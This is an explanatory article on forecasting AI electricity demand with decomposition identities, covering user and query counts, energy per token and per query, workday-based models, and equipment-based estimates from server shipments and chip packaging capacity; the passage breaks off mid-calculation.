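# Decomposition methods for forecasting AI energy and compute demand

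## AI electricity demand and the identity that splits it into factors

Companies train and run most artificial intelligence (AI) systems in data centres, buildings that house computers and their storage, network and cooling equipment. A forecast of AI energy demand estimates how much electricity those computers will use in a future year. Grid operators and governments need such estimates early. A company can open a data centre in two to three years, but the wider energy system takes longer to plan and build, according to *Energy demand from AI* (2025) by the International Energy Agency (IEA).

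Forecasters project AI electricity demand in two main ways. Some use decomposition, splitting the total into factors that multiply to it, such as the number of users and the electricity used per request, then forecasting each factor and multiplying the results. Others extend the total's past growth directly.

### Energy, power and compute

Energy is the electricity that equipment uses over a period. Forecasters state it in watt-hours (Wh) for a single request and in terawatt-hours (TWh, a trillion watt-hours) for a country or the world. Power is the rate of use at a given moment, stated in gigawatts (GW, a billion watts) at grid scale. A steady load of one gigawatt uses 8.76 TWh in a year, because a year has 8,760 hours. The 415 TWh that the IEA estimates for all data centres in 2024 therefore corresponds to a steady load of about 47 GW. Operators have to install more capacity than that because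 equipment seldom runs at full power. Utilisation is equipment's average output or power as a share of its maximum.

*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published estimates of AI energy use, gives a rule for converting energy use per person into grid demand. If a billion people each use 24 Wh a day, the average draw is one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Compute is the amount of calculation done. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP) or approximate it by the number of tokens processed. A FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers, and a token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) assumes 0.75 words per token, so a 300-word answer is about 400 tokens.

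Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total electricity divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.13, the reference value in Bahi's database, means that cooling and other overhead use 13 Wh for every 100 Wh of computing. Forecasters can use PUE to help convert power into compute. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) multiplies the power of all data centres by AI's share of it, divides by a PUE of 1.3, and multiplies by a trillion FLOP per joule (a joule is one watt for one second). AI's share is the least certain of these factors, and the paper allows a wide range for it.

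### What sits inside what

The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer, Singh and colleagues, April 2026) gives the current baseline. Data centres of all kinds used 485 TWh in 2025, up 17 per cent from 2024, while total electricity demand grew 3 per cent. The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030.

AI-focused data centres account for only part of data-centre electricity use, which also covers email, video streaming and online banking. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), which draws on the same IEA data, puts their 2025 use at 155 TWh, up 50 per cent on the year before, and that of all other data centres at 330 TWh. On these figures, AI-focused sites accounted for roughly 50 of the 70 TWh that data centres added in 2025, and use by the rest grew only about 6 per cent.

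"AI-focused" refers to whole data centres, though, and some AI work runs in ordinary ones. Koomey and Masanet's *Understanding AI Energy Use* cites an IEA estimate that AI work on accelerated servers, which have specialised chips, used about 15 per cent of data centre electricity in 2024. The growth figures above imply that AI-focused sites used about 25 per cent that year. Part of the gap is probably electricity for cooling, storage and networks, which is included in the figure for sites but not in the figure for accelerated servers.

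AI work divides into training, which builds a model, and inference, which runs it for users or other software. Training is periodic and very energy-intensive, while inference uses far less energy per task but runs continuously. Companies rarely publish how much electricity each uses. Our World in Data thinks inference probably uses more, and notes that training Grok 4, a large model, took an estimated 0.31 TWh, or 0.2 per cent of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025. That comparison is suggestive at best, because it leaves out the experiments before the final training run and every other company's models.

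Estimates of total data centre electricity use also depend on what they include. S&P Global's figure for 2025 is about 60 per cent higher than the IEA's. S&P includes cryptocurrency mining, which Our World in Data estimates at 150 to 200 TWh and which would explain up to two-thirds of the difference. Comparing an S&P projection with an IEA baseline would therefore count the existing gap between the two series as growth.

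### The four-factor identity

An identity is an equation that is true by definition. The one behind most discussion of AI energy has four factors:

energy = users × queries per user × compute per query × energy per unit of compute

A query here is any request, from a one-line question to a long job for a software agent. With a year as the period, the units are:

users × (queries ÷ user ÷ year) × (FLOP ÷ query) × (Wh ÷ FLOP) = Wh ÷ year

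The units for users, queries and FLOP cancel, which leaves watt-hours per year. If an analyst counts compute in tokens instead of FLOP, the last factor becomes watt-hours per token and the units still cancel.

The factors may not multiply to the total, even if their units cancel, because they can measure different things. If the total is what a site's electricity meter records, energy per unit of compute must include the site's overhead and the machines that sit idle until demand peaks. Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) takes this approach. It adds the electricity used by active chips, the processors and memory around them, idle machines and site overhead, then divides by the number of prompts. This merges compute per query and energy per unit of compute into one factor, energy per query, and many forecasters use this shorter version.

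The factors also have to be means (total divided by count), so Google's published figure, which is for the median prompt, can't be used. Suppose nine requests take 0.3 Wh each and a tenth request, a job for an agent, takes 150 Wh. These numbers are invented, but they are close to Bahi's reference values for a short chat answer and a coding task. The median is 0.3 Wh, and multiplying it by ten gives 3 Wh, while the true total is about 153 Wh. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) addresses this problem by replacing the single typical value with a distribution.

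### Growth rates that add

Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add. If g stands for the change in the natural logarithm of a quantity over a year, then

g(energy) = g(users) + g(queries per user) + g(compute per query) + g(energy per unit of compute)

The table works this through with invented numbers.

| | Year one | Year two | Multiplied by | Change in logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
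| Users | 1 billion | 1.25 billion | 1.25 | +0.22 |
| Queries per user per year | 1,000 | 1,600 | 1.6 | +0.47 |
| Compute per query (FLOP) | 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 2 | +0.69 |
| Energy per unit of compute (Wh per FLOP) | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Total electricity | 1 TWh | 2 TWh | 2 | +0.69 |

Adding ordinary percentage changes would mislead here. The factors changed by +25, +60, +100 and −50 per cent, which sum to +135 per cent, yet the total rose by 100 per cent. The sum is nearly right when factors change by one or two per cent a year, so people who work on slow-moving quantities often add percentages without trouble, but AI's factors change much faster.

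The example also shows how an error in one factor carries through to the total. If energy per unit of compute had fallen by a quarter instead of a half, the total would have been 3 TWh, or 50% higher, even with every other factor correct.

### IPAT and the Kaya identity

This kind of equation came out of an argument about pollution. From late 1969 the biologist Barry Commoner claimed that bad choices of technology accounted for about 95 per cent of the environmental crisis, and that population and rising consumption had little to do with it. The biologist Paul Ehrlich and the physicist John Holdren disagreed. In *Impact of Population Growth* (1971), they wrote total impact as I = P × F, where P is population and F is impact per person. They then rewrote it as I = P × F(P), because they held that impact per person itself depends on population.

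The better-known form followed in their critique of Commoner's book *The Closing Circle*, which they circulated in late 1971:

I = P × A × T (impact = population × affluence × technology)

Affluence means production or income per person, and technology means impact per unit of production. Holdren (2018), in *A Brief History of "IPAT"*, recalls that the purpose of IPAT was to expose the flaws in Commoner's use of a similar identity. A harmful change in technology does more damage in a large, rich society than in a small, poor one, so the damage does not depend on technology alone. Holdren found Commoner's version of the equation no more impressive than noticing that national product equals population times national product per person.

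The Japanese economist Yoichi Kaya applied the same idea to carbon dioxide around 1990. The Kaya identity is:

CO₂ emissions = population × (GDP ÷ population) × (energy ÷ GDP) × (CO₂ ÷ energy)

*What Energy Transition?* (Eule, 2025) describes the purpose of the Kaya identity as measuring emissions from energy use through changes in those four elements. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations panel that assesses climate science, used it to account for the growth of emissions from 1970 to 2004. Population grew 1.6 per cent a year and GDP per person 1.8 per cent, while energy per unit of GDP fell 1.2 per cent and carbon per unit of energy 0.2 per cent. Those rates sum to 2.0 per cent, and emissions grew 1.9 per cent a year, a difference that rounding could explain. The AI identity has the same form, with users in place of population, queries per user in place of GDP per person, and two technical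 ratios as the last factors.

### Explaining the past and forecasting

Analysts use identities in two different ways. One is to explain a past change by crediting part of it to each factor. The shares depend on how the method treats the factors' combined effect. Ehrlich and Holdren observed that American energy use rose 140 per cent between 1940 and 1969 while population rose 53 per cent, and concluded that, on the simplest assumption, population explained 38 per cent of the increase (53 divided by 140). But energy use per person rose about 57 per cent, and 53 plus 57 is only 110. The other 30 points come from the two increases acting together, and the simple method credits none of them to population. Dividing the logarithms of the growth ratios (1.53 and 2.40) instead gives population a share of about 49 per cent.

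Index decomposition methods divide such joint effects among the factors. The most common today is the logarithmic mean Divisa index (LMDI), which *De-carbonization of global energy use during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) dates to 1998. In its additive form, LMDI multiplies the change in each factor's logarithm by the logarithmic mean of the starting and final totals, which is their difference divided by the difference of their logarithms. The contributions then sum exactly to the total change. In the invented example above, more users account for 0.32 TWh of the 1 TWh rise and more queries per user for 0.68 TWh, while heavier queries add 1 TWh and better efficiency removes 1 TWh. *What Drives Energy Use?* (2026) applies a version of the method to the American states from 2006 to 2022, separating the effects of activity, energy intensity and climate with no residual.

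The identity can balance exactly even when some of its factors have not been measured. The IEA reports that energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, while electricity use at AI-focused sites rose by half in 2025. If both figures described the same work, its volume would have risen about fifteenfold. Major providers reported three times as many active users, which leaves a fivefold rise in work per user. Nobody measured that fivefold rise. It is calculated as the number that balances the identity, so it also includes the effects of training, video, new kinds of task and any errors in the other figures.

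The identity also doesn't show what causes energy use to change. Energy use equals the number of bicycles in the world times energy use per bicycle, which is just as true as the Kaya identity. The IPCC cautioned in its report on emissions scenarios that the four Kaya terms are neither fundamental driving forces nor generally independent of one another. *The Global Kaya Identity* (2014) gives an example: a 1 per cent rise in income per person may raise emissions by less than 1 per cent, because higher income can also lower energy use per unit of GDP. The identity also omits investment, according to *Confronting the Kaya Identity with Investment and Capital Stocks* (2011). In the case of AI, energy per unit of compute falls mainly when somebody buys new chips, but the four factors contain no term for that purchase.

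These gaps do limited harm when explaining the past, because the total is already known. They matter much more in forecasting, where someone must supply a future value for every factor and decide how a change in one affects the others. Climate researchers have done this on a large scale. The IPCC's *Baseline scenarios* counts more than 800 emissions scenarios in the literature and discusses their drivers using Kaya's factors. For AI, Koomey and Masanet recommend scenarios over a single projection because demand for the service, efficiency, supply constraints and policy are all so uncertain. A decomposition can also start from equipment instead of users, as the IEA's does with its projections of server shipments.

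Trend extrapolation forecasts a total by extending its past growth, usually at a constant percentage a year. For example, *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) projects energy demand from a starting level and one constant growth rate. The total's growth rate is the sum of its factors' growth rates, so measuring the total's past growth already captures the growth of every factor and their past effects on one another. Forecasters disagree about whether anyone can predict the separate growth rates, and their effects on one another, well enough to forecast the total more accurately than trend extrapolation does.

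## Forecasts built from use: users, queries, compute per query and energy per compute

Forecasters who think they can predict the factors separately often start with the people and software that use AI. They estimate the four factors of the identity one at a time, and supporters of this use-based decomposition argue that each factor can be checked. For example, a company can count its users, and an engineer can measure a server's power use. A critic who doubts the total can identify the factor that looks wrong and offer a better value, whereas someone who doubts a trend line can only propose a different slope.

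People also control the factors in these forecasts. A provider can send easy questions to a small model, a university can choose which AI service it buys, and a regulator can require companies to publish energy per task. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* argues that companies should publish this figure and that institutions should account for energy use when they buy AI services.

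The strongest argument for use-based forecasts is that they can include a new use as soon as somebody thinks of it, whereas the use affects the trend of the total only once it consumes enough electricity to show there. Bahi calculates that if a billion people each asked twenty short questions and gave ten tasks to a software agent every day, the load would be about 63 GW, close to the average power of all the world's data centres in 2026. Few people use AI like that today, but a grid planner can see from the calculation that the agent tasks account for nearly all of the load, and can start tracking how many people delegate work.

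The same paper on institutions uses this reasoning to estimate AI electricity use at Australian universities. It calculates messages per year as headcount × share of people active each week × messages per active person per week × active weeks, then adds the extra model calls that agents make. For a university with 20,000 students, the mean estimate rises from 17.3 MWh a year at 2026 levels of use to 287.4 MWh in a 2030 scenario with heavy use of agents. The ranges are 3.1 to 47.1 MWh for the present and 41.5 to 830.7 MWh for 2030, so even present use is uncertain by a factor of fifteen. The 2030 scenario is a stress test for planners, not a prediction.

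### Users and queries

Users are the easiest factor to observe because companies announce them. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research institute Epoch AI, gives ChatGPT 50 million weekly users in 2023 and roughly a billion in June 2026. By early December, OpenAI was reporting more than 1.2 billion, over 100 million of them paying (DoNews, *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*). Google's Gemini app has passed a billion monthly users, 350 million more than a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). The two totals can't be added to get a number of people, because one is weekly and the other monthly, and some people use both.

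About eight billion people are alive, so ChatGPT's number of users can grow less than sevenfold. No comparable limit applies to total demand, or to the number of requests that software makes without a person typing them.

Companies publish query counts less often than user counts. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT handled about a billion messages a day in December 2024. By July 2025 it handled about 2.5 billion queries a day. Usage data from 2025 imply that each weekly user sent about 26 messages a week. Universities that supply ChatGPT to their students and staff have reported more, with 34 a week at Virginia Tech and about 49 at Cedarville. The 2025 figures are reasonably consistent, because about 670 million users each sending 26 messages a week would produce 2.5 billion a day. If messages per user have not changed since, 1.2 billion users now send about 4.5 billion a day.

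Habits have probably changed, though. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with OpenAI's head of consumer product for ChatGPT, puts the app's search-like queries at about 20 per cent of Google's volume and says it generates 1.5 billion images a week. Bahi's reference value for one image is 1.2 Wh, several times that for a short answer, so a forecast that treats every request as a short text chat will miss some of the energy used to generate images.

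### Tokens, and what a token costs

Compute per query is harder to observe. Ostrovsky puts a chatbot response at roughly 100 trillion calculations, but companies don't publish FLOP per request, so most forecasters count tokens. Google's API, through which other companies' software calls its models, was handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, or about 46 trillion a day. That was 40 per cent more than three months earlier, a rate that would almost quadruple volume in a year. The API alone was then handling about 1,400 trillion tokens a month, whereas all of Google's AI models together processed about 980 trillion a month in mid-2025, according to *Photons = Tokens*. Gemini 4 Neon, launched on 18 November, took 16 days to reach 100 trillion API tokens, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026).

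Tokens per request vary just as much. An ordinary chat answer is about 300 tokens long. A reasoning model, which works through the problem at length in writing before it answers, may produce 5,000, and a question about a long document may require the model to read 10,000.

These tokens do not all use the same energy. A model reads its input in one pass but writes its output one token at a time, which keeps the hardware busy for longer. It can also reuse stored results for text it has already read, known as cached input. In Bahi's database, an analyst estimates that a coding agent uses 1,950 Wh to write a million tokens of output. Reading a million tokens of fresh input takes a fifth of that, 390 Wh, and the same amount of cached input takes only 39 Wh. The analyst derived these figures from other estimates, not measurements. *Photons = Tokens* gives a range of 100 to 2,000 Wh per million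 output tokens, depending on the size of the model.

At October's rate, Google's API handles about 17 quadrillion tokens a year. By the three estimates, that would take 0.7 TWh if every token were cached input, 6.6 TWh if every token were fresh input, and 33 TWh if every token were output. If the estimates are right, the true figure lies within that range, and a forecaster needs the mix of tokens as well as the total to estimate it.

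### From a server's power to energy per query

Forecasters who merge the last two factors into energy per query can work it out from the server that produces the answer. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, use this equation:

energy per query (Wh) = (PUE ÷ 3.6) × (server power × tokens per answer ÷ tokens per second)

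Dividing an answer's length in tokens by the server's total output in tokens per second, across all users, gives the seconds of server time the answer uses. Multiplying that time by the server's power in kilowatts gives the energy in kilojoules, and dividing by 3.6 converts it to watt-hours.

Oviedo and colleagues assume a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips and a maximum draw of 10.2 kW, running at about 70 per cent of that, or 7.14 kW. If it generates 2,300 tokens a second, a speed chosen here to match the paper's result, a 300-token answer takes 0.13 seconds of the server's time and uses about 0.93 kilojoules, or 0.26 Wh. With a PUE of 1.2, the total is 0.31 Wh.

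That is the paper's median for models with more than 200 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The researchers calculated it from 10,000 random combinations of answer length, power and PUE, and the middle half of the results ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 Wh. When the median answer length was 5,000 tokens, the median energy use was 3.91 Wh.

Batching greatly reduces energy per query because a server that processes many requests at once spreads the energy of running the model across all of them, though it needs more memory and replies more slowly. A benchmark that ran one request at a time measured about 1 Wh per query for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. Oviedo and colleagues estimate 0.09 Wh for the same model in large-scale service, and two measurements under realistic conditions gave 0.04 and 0.05 Wh. Using the 1 Wh figure for a commercial chatbot would therefore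 overstate its energy use by a factor of ten or more.

The calculation accounts for utilisation twice. The 70 per cent figure covers the power drawn by a busy server. To cover a whole fleet, the researchers then multiply the total by 1.31, the product of 1.08 for uneven demand through the day, 1.10 for networking and 1.10 for redundant capacity. They present these factors as plausible allowances for a large operator rather than measurements.

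The paper's estimates usually differ from measurements of the same open model by about a factor of two, and not always in the same direction. It estimates 0.39 Wh for Llama 3.1 405B against a measured 0.21, and 0.06 Wh for Mixtral 8x22B against 0.11. Part of the difference comes from what is counted, since most of the measurements cover only the chips. Everyone on the paper works for Microsoft, which sells AI services, and they model open systems because the designs of the leading commercial ones are secret. They also fix the input at 500 tokens, which suits chat but understates the energy used by an agent that rereads a long history at every step.

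Engineers and policymakers can use the equation to see where to intervene. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that better models could cut energy per query by a factor of 1.5 to 10, better serving software by 1.5 to 5, and better hardware and cooling by 1.5 to 2.5. They expect a realistic combination to cut it by a factor of 8 to 20. In their simulation, a billion queries a day use about 0.7 GWh daily. If a tenth of the queries are long, that rises to 1.7 GWh, and efficiency gains at the cautious end of the range bring it back to 0.8 GWh.

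### What companies have measured and disclosed

Google has published the most complete measurement. Its engineers identified every model that serves the Gemini app, including small ones that sort and route prompts, and recorded the power supplied to the machines running them. According to *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, the median text prompt used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. AI chips accounted for 58 per cent of that and idle machines for 10 per cent. The figure excludes training, data storage, users' own devices and the internet outside Google's data centres. When the engineers counted only active chips, as earlier studies had, they got 0.10 Wh for the same prompts.

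Google also reports that the energy used by the median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. If the measurement boundary stayed the same, the median prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024. A forecaster who had measured energy per prompt perfectly that spring and held it constant would have overstated chat energy 33-fold a year later. Google measured its own product, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement, but no other company has disclosed as much about its data centres.

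OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the average ChatGPT query at about 0.34 Wh in a June 2025 blog post, reproduced by the software developer Willison, but gave no method or boundary. The French company Mistral published emissions and water use for one of its models in July 2025, but not energy per answer. Mytton notes in *Energy use of AI inference* that the three disclosures are hard to compare because they use different boundaries, workloads and units.

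Companies have published few new figures in 2026. In February Willison complained that the big laboratories still refused to quantify their energy use fully. Bahi's October survey lists per-query disclosures only from Google, OpenAI and Mistral, all dating from 2025, and no company measurements of agents or commercial video systems. Outsiders are estimating energy use themselves. For Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, researchers ran more than 2,400 tests of open models on known hardware, matched each closed model to the open models that perform most like it, and estimated its energy use from their power curves. Ostrovsky estimates that a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot uses 0.6 Wh. This is higher than Google's figure, partly because it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

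Estimates of the energy used for a short chat answer, at least, have converged. Bahi's database has five estimates for a standard ChatGPT or Gemini answer, or a generic service of that size, and they range from 0.24 to 0.42 Wh. One is Altman's unexplained figure, but the others are Google's measurement and three models from separate groups.

ChatGPT's roughly 4.5 billion messages a day, at 0.34 Wh each, use 1.5 GWh a day, or 0.55 TWh a year. Even at Ostrovsky's 0.6 Wh, the world's most popular chatbot would use about 1 TWh a year, well under one per cent of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025. Most of those data centres' electricity must go to other things, including training, agents and companies' own software, which a count of chat messages leaves out.

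### An early forecast: search with a language model

Forecasts of this type are only a few years old. In *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (*Joule*, 2023), Alex de Vries estimated that a ChatGPT query used about 3 Wh, roughly ten times the 0.3 Wh that Google had given for a web search in 2009. De Vries also considered what would happen if search engines answered with a language model. A recent estimate puts the main search engines at ten billion searches a day, which would use 10.6 TWh a year at 2.9 Wh each.

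Oviedo and colleagues consider the energy factor outdated because it reflects a service without batching or modern serving software. Google's engineers describe it as an estimate based on hardware specifications, a 175-billion-parameter model and assumptions about the length of a typical exchange. It is the highest of 33 estimates for a short chat answer in Bahi's database. By Oviedo and colleagues' figures, the same ten billion queries a day would use about 2.7 TWh a year, or 1.2 TWh with modest efficiency improvements.

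The 3 Wh estimate is less clearly wrong for 2023. If Google's median prompt used 8 Wh in May 2024, 3 Wh for a rival service the year before does not look too high. Critics have mostly compared the estimate with the services of 2025, after two years of improvement.

People took up AI search quickly, as ChatGPT's query volume relative to Google's shows. At current energy per query, though, ChatGPT's search-like queries would use only around a quarter of a terawatt-hour a year. An analyst in 2023 who correctly forecast the number of AI searches would have overestimated their electricity use and missed most of the growth in AI electricity use, which came from elsewhere.

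### Starting from workdays instead of users

An energy engineer published a model in 2026 that changes the starting point. Most forecasts begin with the data centres that companies are building. This one supposes that AI does a given share of the world's work and calculates the electricity that would follow. The unit is an eight-hour human workday, and the identity runs through money:

electricity = workdays × tokens per workday × price per token × delivery share × electricity share ÷ electricity price

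The delivery share is the part of the token price that goes on running the model. It comes from companies' accounts. OpenAI, for example, spent $2.5 billion in the first half of 2025 to deliver services that earned $4.3 billion. The electricity share is the part of that running cost that goes on power, inferred from the cost of building and supplying a one-gigawatt data centre. The last factor is the price of industrial electricity in Texas. The approach is attractive because a forecaster can look up most of these values, as companies publish prices far more readily than energy use.

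Nobody had good data for tokens per workday. The first version of the model assumed about 140 million, at $5 per million tokens. A reader then pointed the author to the research firm SemiAnalysis's published records of an AI agent doing analysts' work, such as building financial models and turning spreadsheets into dashboards. Eight hours' worth of that work cost roughly $7 to $30. Because most of the tokens were cached input, the price came to about $1 per million, so a workday took perhaps 7 to 30 million tokens. The author cut the assumptions to about 10 million tokens per workday and $1 per million tokens.

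The table applies both versions to a billion workers for 250 days a year, with the other factors at the author's present values.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per workday | 140 million | 10 million |
| Price per million tokens | $5 | $1 |
| Spending on tokens per workday | $700 | $10 |
| Delivery share | 60% | 60% |
| Electricity share | 12% | 12% |
| Spending on electricity per workday | $50.40 | $0.72 |
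| Electricity price per kWh | $0.06 | $0.06 |
| Electricity per workday | 840 kWh | 12 kWh |
| Electricity for a billion workers | 210,000 TWh a year | 3,000 TWh a year |

The first version implied more than six times the world's annual electricity use of about 32,000 TWh, and the revised one about 9 per cent of it. The revision cut the token estimate 14-fold and the price fivefold, which together reduced the result 70-fold. The author's central estimate for a billion workers is higher, about 5,000 TWh, because the model draws each factor from a range with a long upper tail, which raises the averages to about 12 million tokens and $1.40.

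The revision reversed the conclusion for modest use. The first version focused on AI doing about 3 per cent of the world's work. With four billion workers, the number implied by the author's totals, this would have needed some 25,000 TWh a year under the old assumptions. Under the new ones it needs 360 TWh, less than data centres already use. The author now focuses on AI doing half of all work, and compares the demand with 4,000 TWh of new generation by 2030. The author concludes that staying within that supply would require keeping tokens to around 10 million per workday. But the model gives 11,000 TWh at 15 million tokens, so 4,000 TWh would allow only about 5.5 million.

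The physical factors provide a check on the price per token. At $5 per million tokens, the model's cost shares imply 6,000 Wh per million, three times the estimate for output tokens in Bahi's database and three times the top of the range in *Photons = Tokens*. That comparison could have shown that the first version was too high, even without the reader's data. The revised price implies 1,200 Wh per million, still thirty times the estimate for cached input, which makes up most of the tokens in the work that the new price comes from. The revised total is therefore probably also too high, if 10 million tokens per workday is right.

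The author trusts that last number least, and it has the most influence on the result. The records cover analysts' work that is easy to split into steps and check, and the author thinks that research, management or other work that needs more context and judgement could take tens or hundreds of millions of tokens a day. At 100 million, with the other revised values unchanged, a billion workers' worth of AI would need 30,000 TWh a year, nearly as much electricity as the whole world uses now.

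## Forecasts built from equipment: chips, power draw, utilisation and cooling

A forecaster can avoid guessing how many tokens a workday takes by starting from the machines that process them. Equipment-based decomposition counts the servers that companies have installed, multiplies by the average power each one draws, and adds the site's overhead:

electricity per year = servers installed × average power per server × 8,760 hours × PUE

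An equipment count covers every use of AI, because training runs and agents use the same kinds of server as chatbots. Total power draw also has a physical limit, because a server cannot draw more than its rated power, the maximum on the manufacturer's specification sheet.

Forecasters can also track equipment before anyone uses it, because operators order AI chips months or years ahead, a new chip factory takes about two years to open, and a handful of companies buy most of the parts that limit output. The two most important parts are high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory that sits beside the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory and processor in one unit. Epoch AI finds that four chip designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90 per cent of the world's supply of both, by value, in 2025. By following those companies and their suppliers, a forecaster can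 see much of the hardware already on order for the next year or two, but there are no such advance orders for queries.

### From shipments to electricity

The most detailed public model of this kind comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Its *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) starts from market researchers' figures for servers and accelerators, the specialised chips that do most AI work. Just over seven million accelerators shipped to the US in 2024, and 19 million are forecast for 2030.

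The first step turns shipments into an installed stock:

stock this year = stock last year + shipments this year − retirements this year

The number of servers retired each year equals the number shipped one lifetime earlier. Smith and colleagues assume that servers with accelerators last five years, so the servers running at the end of 2030 are the ones that shipped from 2026 to 2030.

The next step is average power. A server draws one level of power when it is working and a lower one when it is idle, so

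average power = utilisation × working power + (1 − utilisation) × idle power

Utilisation here refers to computing, not power. It differs between training, which keeps servers busy for weeks, and inference, for which operators must install enough servers for the busiest hour. The last two steps are to multiply by the hours in a year and by PUE.

The table applies these steps to AI servers in the US in 2030. Most of the inputs come from Smith and colleagues: 1.5 million accelerated servers shipped in 2024 and 4.4 million in 2030, idle power at 20 per cent of rated power, utilisation of 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for inference, a fifth of the work going to training, and a PUE of 1.136. The rest are simplifying assumptions: shipments rise by the same number each year, every server is rated at 6 kW, and a working server draws 80 per cent of its rated power. The last two values were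 chosen to give an average power of just over 2 kW, the study's figure for a server with four accelerators.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2029 | Shipments from 2025 to 2029 | 14.8 million servers |
| Retirements in 2030 | Shipments from 2025 | 2.0 million |
| Stock at the end of 2030 | 14.8 + 4.4 − 2.0 | 17.2 million |
| Average utilisation | 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20% | 32% |
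| Average power per server | 0.32 × 4.8 kW + 0.68 × 1.2 kW | 2.35 kW |
| Electricity for the servers | 17.2 million × 2.35 kW × 8,760 hours | 354 TWh |
| Electricity with site overhead | 354 × 1.136 | 402 TWh |

The full model tracks several types of server and adds conventional servers, storage and networks. It projects that AI servers will use 55 per cent of all US data centre electricity in 2030, or about 357 TWh before cooling, which is close to the simplified version's estimate.

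The example also shows why the stock of servers is such a good guide to electricity use. If the servers did half as much work, utilisation would fall to 16 per cent but electricity use by only about a quarter, because idle machines still draw power. A forecaster who knew the stock but not the utilisation could still place the total between 205 TWh, with every server idle all year, and 1,025 TWh, with every server at its rated power. That is a fivefold range, whereas the workday model's result changed 70-fold when its author revised two assumptions.

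### What drives the range for 2030

Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centres of all kinds used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7 per cent of the country's electricity. Their reference case for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8 per cent. They then change one group of assumptions at a time.

| Scenario | What changes | US data centres in 2030 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case | | 649 TWh | |
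| Consolidated deployment | 15% fewer accelerators | 578 TWh | −11% |
| High ASIC | 15% more custom chips | 664 TWh | +2% |
| Low accelerator lifetime | Four years instead of five | 590 TWh | −9% |
| High inference energy | Idle power and inference utilisation both 30% instead of 20% | 782 TWh | +21% |
| All low values together | | 521 TWh | −20% |
| All high values together | | 843 TWh | +30% |

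The bottom two rows give the study's full range, 9.5 to 15.3 per cent of US electricity. They also include slightly wider assumptions about training utilisation and server life. The researchers call the combination a stress test because the factors are unlikely to all reach their extremes in the same direction.

How operators run the servers has the largest single effect on AI electricity, and the number of servers matters less. In the worked example, raising idle power to 30 per cent adds 17 per cent to AI electricity, raising inference utilisation adds 12 per cent, and doing both adds 28 per cent. Idle power has the larger effect because an average AI server in this model spends about two-thirds of its time idle.

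The evidence on idle power is thin. Measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory and a hardware architect at a large chip manufacturer both supported the 20 per cent figure. But other industry experts told the researchers that operators may keep servers in a more active state so that they respond faster, and that idle power could then reach 50 per cent of rated power. Smith and colleagues used 30 per cent for their high scenario. Assuming 50 per cent for every AI server adds about 210 TWh to the worked example, more than the 194 TWh between the reference case and the top of the published range. If those experts are right about most AI data centres, the range is too narrow.

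A four-year server life removes the 2026 shipments from the stock, which cuts the estimate by about 58 TWh in the worked example and 59 TWh in the full model. Both calculations hold shipments constant. If servers fail early and operators replace them, shipments will rise and much of that reduction will disappear.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) has little effect on forecasts of AI energy demand. The study estimates it at 1.145 for AI sites in 2024 and 1.136 in 2030, so eliminating all overhead would reduce estimated demand by less than the uncertainty about idle power.

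### Counting from the packaging line

Smith and colleagues buy their shipment data from market research firms, so outsiders can't check it. Alex de Vries-Gao, who estimated in 2023 that a ChatGPT query uses 3 Wh, later tried to work out the number of chips from further up the supply chain. *Artificial intelligence* (de Vries-Gao, 2025), a commentary in *Joule*, starts with the packaging lines of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that packages the main AI chips of Nvidia, AMD and Google. TSMC told investors in 2023 and 2024 that it could not meet demand for this packaging, so its capacity sets an approximate limit on how many AI chips the industry could make.

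Analysts estimate that TSMC could package about 327,400 wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) in 2024. Nvidia took 48 per cent of them. After subtracting the wafers for a newer design, de Vries-Gao assigns 115,059 to Nvidia's Hopper chips. At 29 chips a wafer, that makes about 3.3 million chips, each with a rated power of 700 W.

Repeating this for every Nvidia and AMD chip from 2023 and 2024 gives 3.8 GW of rated power. Those two companies used 57 per cent of the packaging capacity, and if the remaining 43 per cent made chips with similar power needs, the total is 6.7 GW. The rest of each server, such as processors, memory and fans, adds at least 79 per cent, which brings it to 12.0 GW. De Vries-Gao then assumes that servers draw 65 per cent of their rated power on average and that PUE is 1.2:

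12.0 GW × 0.65 × 1.2 = 9.4 GW

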